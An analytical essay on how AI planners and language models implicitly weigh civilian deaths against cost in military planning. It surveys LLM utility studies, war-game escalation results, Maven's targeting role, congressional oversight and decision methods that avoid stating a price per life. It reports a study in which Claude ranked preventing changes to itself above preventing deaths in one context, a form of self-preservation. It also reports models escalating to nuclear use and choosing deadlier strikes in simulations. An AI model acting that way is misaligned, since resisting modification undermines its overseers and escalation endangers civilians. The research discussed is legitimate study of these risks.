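Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such utilities stay stable when the task changes. Earlier checks had varied the wording, the language or the order of the options, and the utilities had remained stable. Trhlik and colleagues had the model choose between A and B while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. The model could reason at some length before answering.

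The researchers tested five models: Alibaba's Qwen3, Mistral Small 4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Meta's Llama. Each model made 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes, which covered human life, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems and the model's own survival.

The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 (1 means the same order). But 61% of the outcomes reliably changed rank between at least one pair of contexts. The order was less stable among outcomes about human life, such as preventing one death in each of seven world regions. For these, the correlation averaged 0.88 overall and 0.71 between the two contexts that differed most. The lowest correlation varied a good deal by model and was 0.42 for Qwen but 0.96 for Claude.

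Claude ranked the regions in nearly the same order across contexts, but the weight it gave lives relative to other things changed. In a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to itself above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues measured exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, then compared the rates across contexts. The largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest for the median pair of outcomes, and about 1.9 times the smallest for a life against $1m or $100m. They conclude that the money equivalent of a life can nearly double with the context.

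That conclusion needs care because a ratio of utilities is not an amount of money. Suppose that $1 has a utility of zero and each tenfold increase adds one, so that $1m has a utility of 6. A life with a utility of 6 is then worth $1m. If another context raises the life's utility to 9, its ratio to the utility of $1m rises by only half, but the life is now worth $1bn. So if a model's utility for money flattens out like a logarithmic curve, the dollar figure could shift far more than the ratio. The largest shifts in the study may also exaggerate the problem, since dividing by a utility close to zero produces huge ratios. The comparisons with $1m and $100m should be less affected.

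### Do the preferences reach beyond the questionnaire?

A model's answers to forced choices could be consistent without affecting its other work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the measurement on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of choices held back for testing.

The researchers then told each model that it was in a competition, for example to write the best essay, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. Each model competed once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for one it had ranked low. A panel of other models judged the two pieces of work without knowing which was which. Across essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Work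 from models urged to do their best won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect extra effort.

This is good evidence against the fear that a model will work harder for the nationalities it ranks higher, but it is less reassuring about planning. A planner that compares plans A, B and C is making something close to the forced choice in which the preferences appeared, and it can favour one plan without working any harder. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a study by Slama and colleagues that is relevant because planners give advice. In that study, models' advice about donations followed their preferences, although the effects on the quality of their work were mixed or absent.

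Neither *LLMs Contain Multitudes* nor Zhou and Ackerman's paper covers models released after mid-2026, so the specific rates they report may already be out of date. A ministry that adopted a newer model would have to measure that model's rates, using prompts its own staff write.

### A weight that comes from the prompt

Changing a prompt, the text that users and engineers give a model before it answers, can change the value that the model's choices imply for preventing a death. Suppose the port planner is a language model, and its choices imply $3m per death when the staff ask for a technical appendix. If they ask for a briefing paper instead, the figure is 1.9 times as high, at $5.7m. The planner then switches from plan A to plan B, and 500 fewer people are likely to die, although the intelligence, the costs and the minister's instructions are the same. The same proportional rise from $5m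 to $9.5m would make no difference, because the planner would choose plan B at both values.

In the first case, part of the weight comes from whoever designed the template for briefing papers, perhaps a contractor who never thought about casualties. Two officers with the same facts could get different recommendations because they used different templates. An officer who wanted plan A could also try several formats until one led the model to recommend it, and the file would include only that last attempt.

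Leaving out the context does not solve this. Trhlik and colleagues found that the neutral version's rankings differed from the rest more than those of any other context except Reddit. Asking the same question many times doesn't solve it either, because repetition averages out random variation but not the effect of the template, which stays the same each time.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open why the answers change. A model may draw on different values in different contexts, or it may be predicting what each kind of reader expects. Predicting expectations would be closer to a planner's job of serving its principal. But a document's format gives little evidence of how many deaths a particular minister would accept for a port.

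Telling a model what to prioritize changes how it weighs competing values, but the change is not always proportionate. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) told models to be informative or kind when commenting on, say, a bad cake. The models shifted in the expected direction, but further than people do with the same instructions. An order to "take care of civilians" might therefore change the weight an AI planner gives civilians by much more or less than the commander meant.

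None of the five contexts was military. How much the rate would change between two formats for an operations order is unknown, but a defence ministry could easily test it.

### War games with language models

Several studies put models in charge of states or armed forces. Most measure how far the models escalate, and only one of the studies below quantifies civilian deaths.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) simulates an air war among six invented countries, all run by the same model. On each of 14 turns, a country picks up to three of 30 actions, from sending a message to bombing a city. Drinkall ran 90 simulations with three models and estimated the civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target by averaging three similar attacks in a database of real conflicts. The estimate was 5 deaths for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 86 for a refugee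 camp and 221 for a residential city.

| Model | Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Expected deaths per scored strike, turns 1–4 | Expected deaths per scored strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About a third | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About a sixth | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All the models chose deadlier strikes as the war went on. Llama hit civilian targets more often than Gemini. GPT-4o's count did not differ reliably from either. Drinkall concludes that when an armed force chooses a model, it also chooses how much risk to civilians it will tolerate.

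The scores show a model's tolerance for deaths, but not how many deaths it would accept for a given gain, because Drinkall did not measure what each strike gained. The study also assigned zero deaths to strikes on military targets, so bombing an arms factory in a crowded suburb counts as killing no one. Because the scores are averages, they can fall even when expected deaths rise. A model that hits one railway station scores 30, with 30 expected deaths. If it also hits a bridge, expected deaths rise to 35 but its score falls to 17.5.

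The menu of options may also have encouraged violence. Drinkall notes that half of the 30 options used force, and a real staff would not offer a commander a refugee camp as a target. The models were also ordinary commercial ones from 2025 or earlier. But when an AI planner drafts its own options, no staff has ruled out targets such as a refugee camp beforehand.

Nuclear war games are better evidence of how models respond to pressure than of how they weigh casualties. In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games, choosing from verbal descriptions of 30 steps that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model gave way or withdrew, though some reduced the violence. Against the other models, Claude won every game without a deadline but only 33% with one, while GPT-5.2 rose from no wins to 75%. Payne also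 describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid losing at a deadline. The sample is small, but a commander's deadline is the sort of detail a real prompt would contain.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions instead of long games. It used 151 scenarios written by international relations experts and varied which country the model was advising. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models picked one of five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The main measure is the share of answers that threaten or use nuclear weapons, so it does not count deaths. That share ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

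The researchers asked each question five times, shuffling the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often after extra sentences that raised the stakes and mentioned a nuclear strike. Some of this may be sensible, since a weak state whose survival is threatened has different options from a strong one, but Jensen and colleagues say they cannot tell from their design. They also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, which is harder to defend.

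Studies of models that draft plans have tested qualities other than these weights. Drinkall describes COA-GPT, a 2024 system for writing courses of action, which was tested on speed, fit with strategy and response to a commander's comments. The US military's Thunderforge project, which began in March 2025, aims to use such tools to draft operations plans and test them in simulated wars for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The military's models may have different training and prompts from the commercial models studied in war games, so the weights they supply could be better or worse.

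### Maven in the war with Iran

The AI system with the largest known role in a war is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to find possible targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that American forces have used it in targeting since at least 2019. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a programme of record, which gives it long-term status. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article that cites Reuters, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

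Officials have confirmed parts of this. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said his forces were using a variety of advanced AI tools. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes the military as saying the tools help it sift through vast amounts of data in seconds. In a video described by ABC 17 News, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how Maven identifies possible targets and passes them into a workflow for commanders to consider.

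The most specific evidence comes from a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer swore that a government version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to workflows in Maven. Those workflows helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. So a language model had some part in choosing or processing targets, though the statement as Just Security reports it doesn't make clear whether Grok summarised documents, ranked targets or recommended strikes.

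The pace of targeting leaves little time to correct a bad weight. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That was ten times as many as it could process before Maven. Experts told ABC 17 News that nobody should let machines judge how many civilian deaths are acceptable. But a system can influence that judgement without making it. If it ranks targets by military value alone, officers who work down the list will reach a valuable target crowded with civilians before a slightly less valuable one with no civilians nearby.

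It is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike on the girls' school in Minab, as Just Security said in a later discussion of protected buildings. Its article on Congress noted reports that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If those reports are accurate, the main failure was human.

### What Congress has asked

Members of Congress have struggled to learn basic facts about the Pentagon's use of AI. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that the leaders of the committee that oversees the Pentagon did not know how it was using AI against Iran. Senator Mark Kelly and others asked officials for more openness. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary on 12 June, after the Pentagon had cut most of its civilian protection staff. He asked whether the group developing autonomous weapons had its own specialists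 in civilian harm, and how a new policy would deal with the risks of AI targeting recommendations (DefenseScoop, 2026).

At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting might move faster than people could check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and two co-authors were still proposing questions for Congress to ask about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026, *Questions for Congress*).

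There appears to be no public account of how Maven, or any model inside it, weighs civilian deaths against military gain. The software may not weigh them at all, if it only finds targets and officers do all the weighing. It may rank targets without counting civilians, which gives their deaths a weight of zero in the ranking. It may apply a limit on civilian deaths that commanders chose and classified. Or a language model may supply a weight that nobody chose. Even the Pentagon might not know which is true because, as the Brennan Center points out, company secrecy makes it hard for the military to inspect targeting algorithms for hidden biases.

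The choice of supplier could matter too. In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over mass surveillance and fully automated attacks, and signed a contract with OpenAI instead. It had reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model in the raid that captured Venezuela's president. If Drinkall is right that models differ in how much civilian harm they tolerate, the switch may also have changed the weight given to civilian harm, which neither side was discussing.

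Lawmakers have concentrated on human control. A bipartisan bill would write human oversight of AI weapons into federal law, Axios reported in *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The policy would then cover planners like the one in the port example.

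Some proposals also require testing. Senator Adam Schiff's bill calls for tests with a realistic civilian presence, and Senator Elissa Slotkin's would require AI systems that use force to make no more errors than trained operators. Just Security criticizes the bills for offering little guidance on what a successful test should show. An error rate can show that a system mistakes tractors for tanks, but not how many deaths it would accept to destroy a real tank, because nobody has given the testers a right answer to that question.

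## How can a planner choose without a stated weight?

A planner can choose without a stated weight by narrowing the options until the leader can pick a plan directly, or by looking for a plan that does fairly well under any weight the leader might have in mind. In the port example, several methods of these kinds lead to plan B. But each method needs another input, such as a limit on deaths, a range of possible weights or a commander to copy, and whoever supplies it partly decides the trade-off that the weight would have set.

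### Showing the frontier

The least demanding method is to discard every plan that another plan beats and show the leader the rest. In the port example, that removes D, and the minister picks from A, B and C. RAND's economists suggested this for bombers in 1951. Researchers now call the general approach multi-objective planning, because it keeps the goals separate instead of adding them into one score.

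*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) sorts problems with several objectives by when the weights become known. If the planner has the weights at the start, it can look for a single best plan. If they will be known only later, it has to prepare a coverage set, which contains at least one best plan for every possible weighting. If nobody is going to state them, the users choose from the set without spelling out the trade-off, as most wartime leaders would.

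*Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) describes an epidemic planner that has to balance public health against economic damage. Its designers thought that choosing the weight between the two was difficult and sometimes unrealistic. The planner therefore tries a range of weights, finds the best policy for each, simulates the results and shows policymakers the likely range of health and economic losses.

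A minister can compare three plans in a morning, but frontiers grow quickly as goals are added. For a large number *n* of random plans, scored on *d* unrelated objectives, *Multi-criteria Similarity-based Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2015) puts the expected number on the frontier at about

(ln *n*)ᵈ⁻¹ ÷ (*d* − 1)!

With 10,000 plans, the formula puts about 9 on the frontier for two objectives, 42 for three, 130 for four and 300 for five, though it runs somewhat low at this size. Money and deaths also trade off against each other, which puts still more plans on the frontier. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) covers the extreme case, in which the number of objectives grows so fast that any given plan is almost certain to be on the frontier, so discarding beaten plans barely narrows the choice.

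Morally useful detail has the same effect. Counting soldiers and civilians separately, for example, can put D back on the frontier.

Somebody then has to draw up a shortlist. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) notes that a frontier often contains too many options for a person to compare, and uses voting theory to choose a smaller set, treating each objective as a voter. Any such rule affects the decision. Suppose the staff have room for only two plans and show A and C, leaving out B. A minister who would pay $5m to avoid a death and one who would pay $10m would both have picked B, but now the first picks A and the second picks C.

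The method also requires the minister to be available, which is reasonable to expect for a landing weeks away but not for a strike on a moving target.

### Reporting break-even rates

The staff can make the frontier easier to use by adding the rates at which the best plan changes. For the port, it changes from A to B at $4m a death and from B to C at $20m. A minister torn between $8m and $15m can pick B, which is best at both, without naming a price.

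With one unknown weight, a computer can sort any number of plans and report the few rates at which the best plan changes. With two unknown weights, such as the value of a death and the value of the port, the staff can draw a map showing which plan is best for each pair of values, but they can't draw a useful map for five.

Break-even rates are less objective than they look because they depend on which plans are on the list. The same plan can seem good value or too expensive depending on what it is compared with. Moving from B to C costs $20m for each death avoided. If the staff had never drafted B, they would compare C with A instead. C costs $7bn more than A and would result in 750 fewer deaths, or about $9.3m for each death avoided.

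The rates also leave a written record that critics can quote. If the staff write only that another $5bn would avoid about 250 deaths, critics can still calculate that this is about $20m per death avoided, but the minister has not signed a document that states that figure.

If a language model drafts the comparison, it can apply its own weight without stating it. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, studied this in emergency medicine. They asked models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. From the two answers, they inferred how many needless referrals each model treated as equivalent to one missed emergency. If that number is five, for example, the model should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 1 in 6.

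When nobody stated a priority, the implied ratio varied widely between models and changed with how much they reasoned. When the researchers stated one, the more capable models moved towards it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not as far as instructed, and GPT-5-mini hardly moved with minimal reasoning. So a model may not use the weight it is given. It seems safer to have the model estimate money and deaths and leave the comparison to ordinary arithmetic, which applies the stated weight exactly.

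### Setting a limit on deaths

A leader who refuses to price a death may still be willing to limit the number of deaths, as armed forces did with casualty cut-off values. The planner then has to

minimise money, subject to deaths ≤ *K*,

where *K* is the limit.

| Limit on expected deaths | Plan that takes the port | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 900 or more | A | $2bn |
| 400 to 899 | B | $4bn |
| 150 to 399 | C | $9bn |
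| Below 150 | None | – |

A limit of 500 selects B and a limit of 300 selects C. A computer can check thousands of plans against the limit, and an officer can apply it at night without consulting anyone, so this method works well when there are many plans or little time.

The shadow price of a limit on deaths is the money the government would save by allowing one more death. If *m*(*K*) is the lowest cost of taking the port with at most *K* deaths, and plans vary smoothly, the shadow price is −*m*′(*K*), the slope of the cost curve with its sign reversed. As long as each further death avoided costs more than the one before, a planner that used this price as its weight *w* would choose the same plan, so setting a limit amounts to setting a weight.

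With only three plans, the shadow price is zero at almost every limit and very large where the planner switches plans. Lowering the limit from 899 to 400 changes nothing, but lowering it from 400 to 399 moves the planner from B to C, which costs $5bn more and avoids 250 deaths. A minister who says "fewer than 400" instead of "no more than 400" has therefore chosen C over B, perhaps without noticing.

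Limits can also select plans that no weight would select. Suppose a plan H costs $7bn and leads to 280 expected deaths. It is on the frontier because B leads to more deaths and C costs more. But moving from B to H costs $25m per death avoided, while moving from H to C costs only about $15m, so anyone willing to pay for H should go on to C. No value of *w* makes H the best plan, yet a limit of 300 deaths selects it. *Multi-criteria Similarity-based Anomaly Detection* proves that, in large random sets, such plans make up at least a sixth of the frontier with two objectives and at least a fifth with three. H makes sense for a leader who has a real reason to stay below 300, such as a promise to an ally, but it is poor value for one who just wanted a round number.

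The limit also doesn't change when costs do. If C turned out to cost $30bn, a planner with a limit of 300 would still choose it over B, at $104m for each death avoided. A planner should therefore report the cost of the limit along with the chosen plan.

Separate limits for separate operations can waste lives, just as separate rates did in the example of two teams designing a bomber. A single limit across all the operations would let the planner spend the money where it saves the most lives.

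A strong planner that searches thousands of plans for the cheapest one below the limit will tend to find plans with underestimated deaths, because those look safe without any spending on safety. The harder it searches, the less reliable its estimate of 299 deaths becomes. Rechecking the casualty estimates for the winning plan with different methods and staff would catch some of these errors.

### Choosing the smallest worst regret

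A leader who won't name a rate or a limit may still accept a range. Suppose everyone agrees that avoiding a death is worth between nothing and $40m. A plan's regret at a given rate is its total cost, counting deaths at that rate, minus the total cost of the cheapest plan at the same rate. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the plan whose largest regret over the range is smallest.

| Plan | Regret at $0 a death | Regret at $40m a death | Worst regret |
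|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $23bn | $23bn |
| B | $2bn | $5bn | $5bn |
| C | $7bn | $0 | $7bn |

At $40m a death, A totals $38bn, B $20bn and C $15bn, so picking A would be $23bn worse than picking C. The planner picks B because its total is never more than $5bn above the lowest. It only has to check the two ends of the range, because each plan's total rises in a straight line with the rate, and the gap between one straight line and the lowest of several is always largest at one end.

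Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer this rule to maximin, under which a planner prepares for the worst outcome without considering whether another plan would have done better. For the port, a planner using maximin values every death at $40m and picks C. At the range's average of $20m a death, B and C tie at $12bn. The three rules give different results from the same range, so choosing one requires a judgement about how cautious to be.

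The range has a larger effect. If it starts at zero, A wins when the upper end is below $8m and B wins when it is between $8m and $48m. Above $48m, C wins because B's worst regret exceeds C's, which is $7bn. An analyst who sets the upper end at $50m instead of $45m has therefore chosen C over B for the minister. A leader who insists that no price is too high has in effect set no upper end, and the plan with the fewest deaths then always wins. Estimates from past American decisions run from close to zero to about $90m in today's money, so a planner that used them as its range would choose C.

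The answer also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose the port is worth $9bn and the minister allows plan E, which leaves it alone. With a death still valued at between $0 and $40m, the worst regrets become $26.5bn for A, $8.5bn for B, $7bn for C and $7.5bn for E. Adding E therefore changes the recommendation from B to C, which now has the smallest worst regret, even though the planner does not recommend E itself. This happens because at $40m a death, not attacking is the best choice, and attacking with B is a worse mistake than attacking with C. An officer who wanted C could add E to get that result, and a machine that drafts thousands of plans could change the recommendation in the same way without anyone intending it.

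The rule is quick to compute for a list of finished plans and one unknown rate, and the planner can apply it without consulting anyone if the leader has approved the range beforehand. It becomes hard to compute when a plan is a long series of decisions with many unknown values. Regan and Boutilier could compute exact answers only for small problems, and *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Kim, 2012) starts from the result that the general problem is intractable. Regan and Boutilier's faster approximation was off by well under 10% on average, but it can understate the worst regret and so make a plan look safer than it is.

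### Asking a few good questions

Each answer from the leader narrows the range of possible weights. Regan and Boutilier ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether something is worth at least a certain amount, and pick the questions that matter most to the choice. For the port, the planner should first ask whether avoiding a death is worth at least $20m. If the minister says yes, C is best and the questions can stop. If not, asking the same question about $4m decides between A and B. The minister can give these answers, at most two, without hearing a price per life, because asking whether to spend another $5bn to avoid 250 deaths is the same as asking about $20m a death.

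The approach can work even when many values are unknown. Regan and Boutilier tested it on 20 random planning problems, each with 50 unknown values, by asking about the values that most affected the current plan or its strongest rival. On average, they found a provably best plan after fewer than 100 questions and a nearly perfect one after fewer than 50. By then they had removed only about a third of the original uncertainty. Always asking about the value with the widest range removed five-sixths of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. A second problem, about sharing computing resources between servers, had 900 unknown values. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of those values.

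A planner can therefore choose well with little information about what the leader values, provided it is the right information. But in these experiments a computer answered the questions, using fixed values and making no mistakes. A minister will not answer 100 questions, and the experiments on protected values suggest that a minister's answers would depend on how the staff phrased the questions.

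Recent work suggests that a planner should show people plans instead of asking about their preferences. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that plan trips and shopping. People's requests contain conditions that sound strict, such as restaurants rated at least 3.8, but that rule out plans they would happily take. Someone might accept a rating of 3.3 if the meals were much cheaper, but they can't say so in advance because it depends on which restaurants exist. The researchers built simulated users with hidden preferences of this kind. They gave each agent ten chances to ask a question or show a plan, then checked whether its revised request allowed the plans the user would accept.

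With the one missing trade-off added, a planner delivered an acceptable plan in 55% of cases, up from 12%. Left to themselves, agents mostly asked questions, and even the best accepted only 32% of the acceptable plans, weighted by how much the user cared. Showing the user plans was also compared with asking about preferences, using a score from 0 to 100 that rewards accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. With ten chances each, showing plans scored 9.7 points higher with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 11.2 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

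A minister who asks for at most 300 deaths has ruled out B. But the same minister might, after seeing B and C side by side, accept 400 deaths if the plan costs less than $5bn. The planner could then rewrite the request as "at most 300 deaths, or at most 400 if the plan costs under $5bn" and apply this rule to thousands of other plans.

I would be careful about applying the result to war, though. Each simulated user had fixed opinions about every possible plan and would trade almost anything except a single deal-breaker. Twenty human participants judged some of the cases much as the simulation did, but they were choosing trips. A leader who has no settled rate may form one from the plans on the screen, so whoever chooses which plans to show first would help set it.

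The planner also needs a rule for when to stop asking. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) sets a strict one for tasks such as finding an apartment that suits several residents. When a preference is missing, an AI system should act only on an option that is best whatever that preference is. If the rate for the port could be anything from zero to $40m, no plan meets this test. If it lies between $4m and $20m, the planner can choose B. Unlike minimax regret, which always produces a plan, this rule can leave the planner without one at a deadline.

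Some leaders will answer that they can't compare B with C. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people often find it difficult to rank everything when several goals are involved. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) therefore lets people answer "indifferent" or "incomparable" as well as choosing an option. A minister who is indifferent between B and C values a death at $20m, and a $100m discount on C would tip the choice, whereas a minister who finds them incomparable still couldn't choose after the discount. A planner that treats "I can't say" as indifference would record a rate of $20m per death that the minister never held.

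### Treating the order as evidence

A planner can also treat the leader's order as evidence of what the leader wants, rather than as a complete statement of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for robots. In its example, an engineer tells a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has tested the robot only on grass and dirt, so her instructions do not mention lava. A robot that follows them literally drives into the lava. A robot that knows where she tested it can infer that she would have written the same instructions whether or not she minded lava, so they are no evidence that lava is safe.

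The calculation starts from an assumption about how people write goals. The probability that someone with true goal *w*\* states goal *w̃* is proportional to

exp(*β* × true value of what *w̃* leads to in the cases the writer had in mind),

where *β* measures how good the writer is at stating goals. Working backwards gives a probability for each possible true goal. The robot then plans cautiously, avoiding places where the likely goals disagree. In a simple simulated world, this did much better than taking the goal literally.

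Suppose the minister sees a briefing on plans B, C and D, and orders the staff to take the port as cheaply as possible. The staff would choose B under that order, but they would also choose it at any rate from zero to $20m a death. The order therefore gives little indication of whether the minister cares nothing for lives or would pay $15m to save one. An AI planner then searches more widely and finds plan A, with 900 expected deaths, and plan G, which costs $1.7bn and has 3,000 expected deaths. If the planner takes the order literally, it must choose G because it is the cheapest. If it treats the order as evidence of the minister's rate, it recognizes that the minister had not seen a plan like G. It then keeps the whole range from zero to $20m and recommends B under minimax regret.

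The same order would mean something else after a different briefing. If the minister had seen A as well and still asked for the cheapest plan, that would suggest a rate below $4m. The method therefore needs a record of what the leader saw, and the planner can infer much more if the staff keep every briefing as well as the orders. The method also relies on hidden judgements about how carefully the leader wrote the order and which plans count as ones they had in mind. Working out what each possible order would have led to takes a lot of computation, but the planner can do most of it before a crisis.

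### What silence is evidence of

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret speech. Someone who says some of the apples are red usually means not all are, because otherwise they would have said "all". If the same reasoning applied to ministers, silence about deaths would mean deaths did not matter.

But this reasoning works only when a leader can easily state a rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a rate after silence is proportional to its prior probability times the chance that a leader with that rate would stay silent. If fear of voters or courts would keep any leader quiet, that chance is the same for every rate, so silence doesn't change the probabilities. The planner should then keep the range it started with, not conclude that the weight is zero.

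A planner can learn from a leader's silence if leaders with some rates are more likely to stay silent than others. Spending freely to protect soldiers is popular, so a leader with a high rate has more reason to mention it. Suppose the planner initially considers rates of $3m, $10m and $30m equally likely, and believes that a leader at $30m would mention the rate 40% of the time and a leader at either lower rate 10% of the time. After silence, the chance of $30m falls from 33% to 25%. That is a small shift, and it rests on a guess about how politicians behave.

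*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) illustrates a general point with a person and a robot building a shape from blocks. What the robot can learn from one of the person's moves depends on what the person would have done in every other case. The planner therefore needs a theory of why its principal has not stated a weight before it can learn anything from that silence. The likely reasons, such as fear of voters or the need to keep secrets from an enemy, support different conclusions.

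### Leaving the choice to the leader

The block-building robot is playing an assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine pursue the person's goal but only the person knows what it is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applied this model to the video game Minecraft, where an AI system helps someone build a structure without knowing the design. To do this, the system needs a second model that predicts how the person will respond. A company can collect many hours of people building houses to train that model, but a war planner would need thousands of recordings of prime ministers choosing landings, which nobody has.

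Assistance games still help the planner decide whether to act or leave the choice to the leader. Suppose the planner thinks that rates of $3m and $30m are equally likely. Its best guess is plan B, which is on average $1.5bn worse than whichever plan is actually best. It avoids that loss if it instead offers A and C to a minister who always picks correctly. But a wrong pick costs about $10bn on average, so deferring is better only if the minister picks wrongly less than about 15% of the time and any delay costs less than the loss avoided.

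Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a machine will always stay under the supervision of a fully rational person, but will stay under the supervision of a person who makes mistakes only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about what that person wants. They also show that someone who has to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the machine. A minister who cannot compare B with C may pick B on Monday and C on Tuesday. The planner would count that as an error, and after enough such errors it would stop asking the minister. A planner that allows for incomplete preferences would recognize that the minister has no rate for trading B against C, so neither choice is an error.

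### Copying a chosen decision-maker

A planner could copy a person whose judgement the leader trusts, instead of working out what the leader wants. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, started a programme called In the Moment to try this on decisions where people don't agree on a right answer. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, explained that the usual way of testing AI requires people to agree on the correct outcome. In the Moment instead tests whether a system decides as a particular person would.

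Its first subject was battlefield medicine. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe four traits that the evaluation team measured in medics:

- how far they favour patients who were not to blame for the situation
- how far they favour members of their own unit
- how much they protect their own safety
- whether they search for more casualties or stay with the patients they have

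Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Steerable Pluralism* how one contractor, Kitware, turns such a profile into decisions. A language model scores each option from 0 to 1 on every trait. The system then uses ordinary arithmetic to pick the option whose scores are closest, in straight-line distance, to the person's profile. The language model doesn't make the choice, which limits the influence of its own preferences, and users can inspect the scores.

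The programme's results are encouraging but modest. Systems set to a target profile matched it better than unadjusted ones did on all four traits. In a study of 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, participants preferred a system aligned with them to an unadjusted one in 85% of choices. They also trusted a system more when it matched them more closely, but the link was weak. The correlation was about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the differences in trust. The pilot study *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) found that 263 civilians with no medical training also trusted a system more when its decisions matched their own.

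The 85% does not show that medics would hand over the decision, because they were choosing between two AI systems. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives 85% as the programme's target for how often people prefer aligned systems to unadjusted ones, up from 60%. The company's later post, *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), describes the same figures as the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI, which is a much bolder goal. People may also prefer a system simply because it agrees with them. A medic who favours their own unit will trust a system that does the same, even though it could disadvantage other patients.

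None of the four traits involves money, so engineers would have to adapt the method for the port. Suppose they score sparing lives from 0 at 900 deaths to 1 at 150, and thrift from 0 at $9bn to 1 at $2bn. A plan that misses the commander's profile by 75 deaths is then as far from it as one that misses by $700m, which implies a rate of about $9.3m a death. If the engineers had run the scale for lives from 3,000 deaths to none, the rate would have been about $2.3m. Nobody would have debated either rate, because choosing the ends of a scale looks like a technical detail.

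Matching a profile can also select a plan that is worse than another on every measure. On the original scales, plan D scores 0.6 for sparing lives and 0.29 for thrift. A commander whose past choices were wasteful might have a profile of 0.6 and 0.3, and D would be the closest match even though B is cheaper and leads to fewer deaths. A close match makes sense for traits such as staying or searching, where more is not always better. For deaths and money, the planner should first discard any plan that another plan beats on both.

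Copying suits decisions that cannot wait, because the system needs no further human input once it has the profile. That is part of the method's appeal to the Pentagon. According to Kitware, the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity and aims to let AI decide without a person overseeing each choice. DARPA's *In the Moment*, the agency's current description of the programme, mentions aligning "super intelligence" with individual humans.

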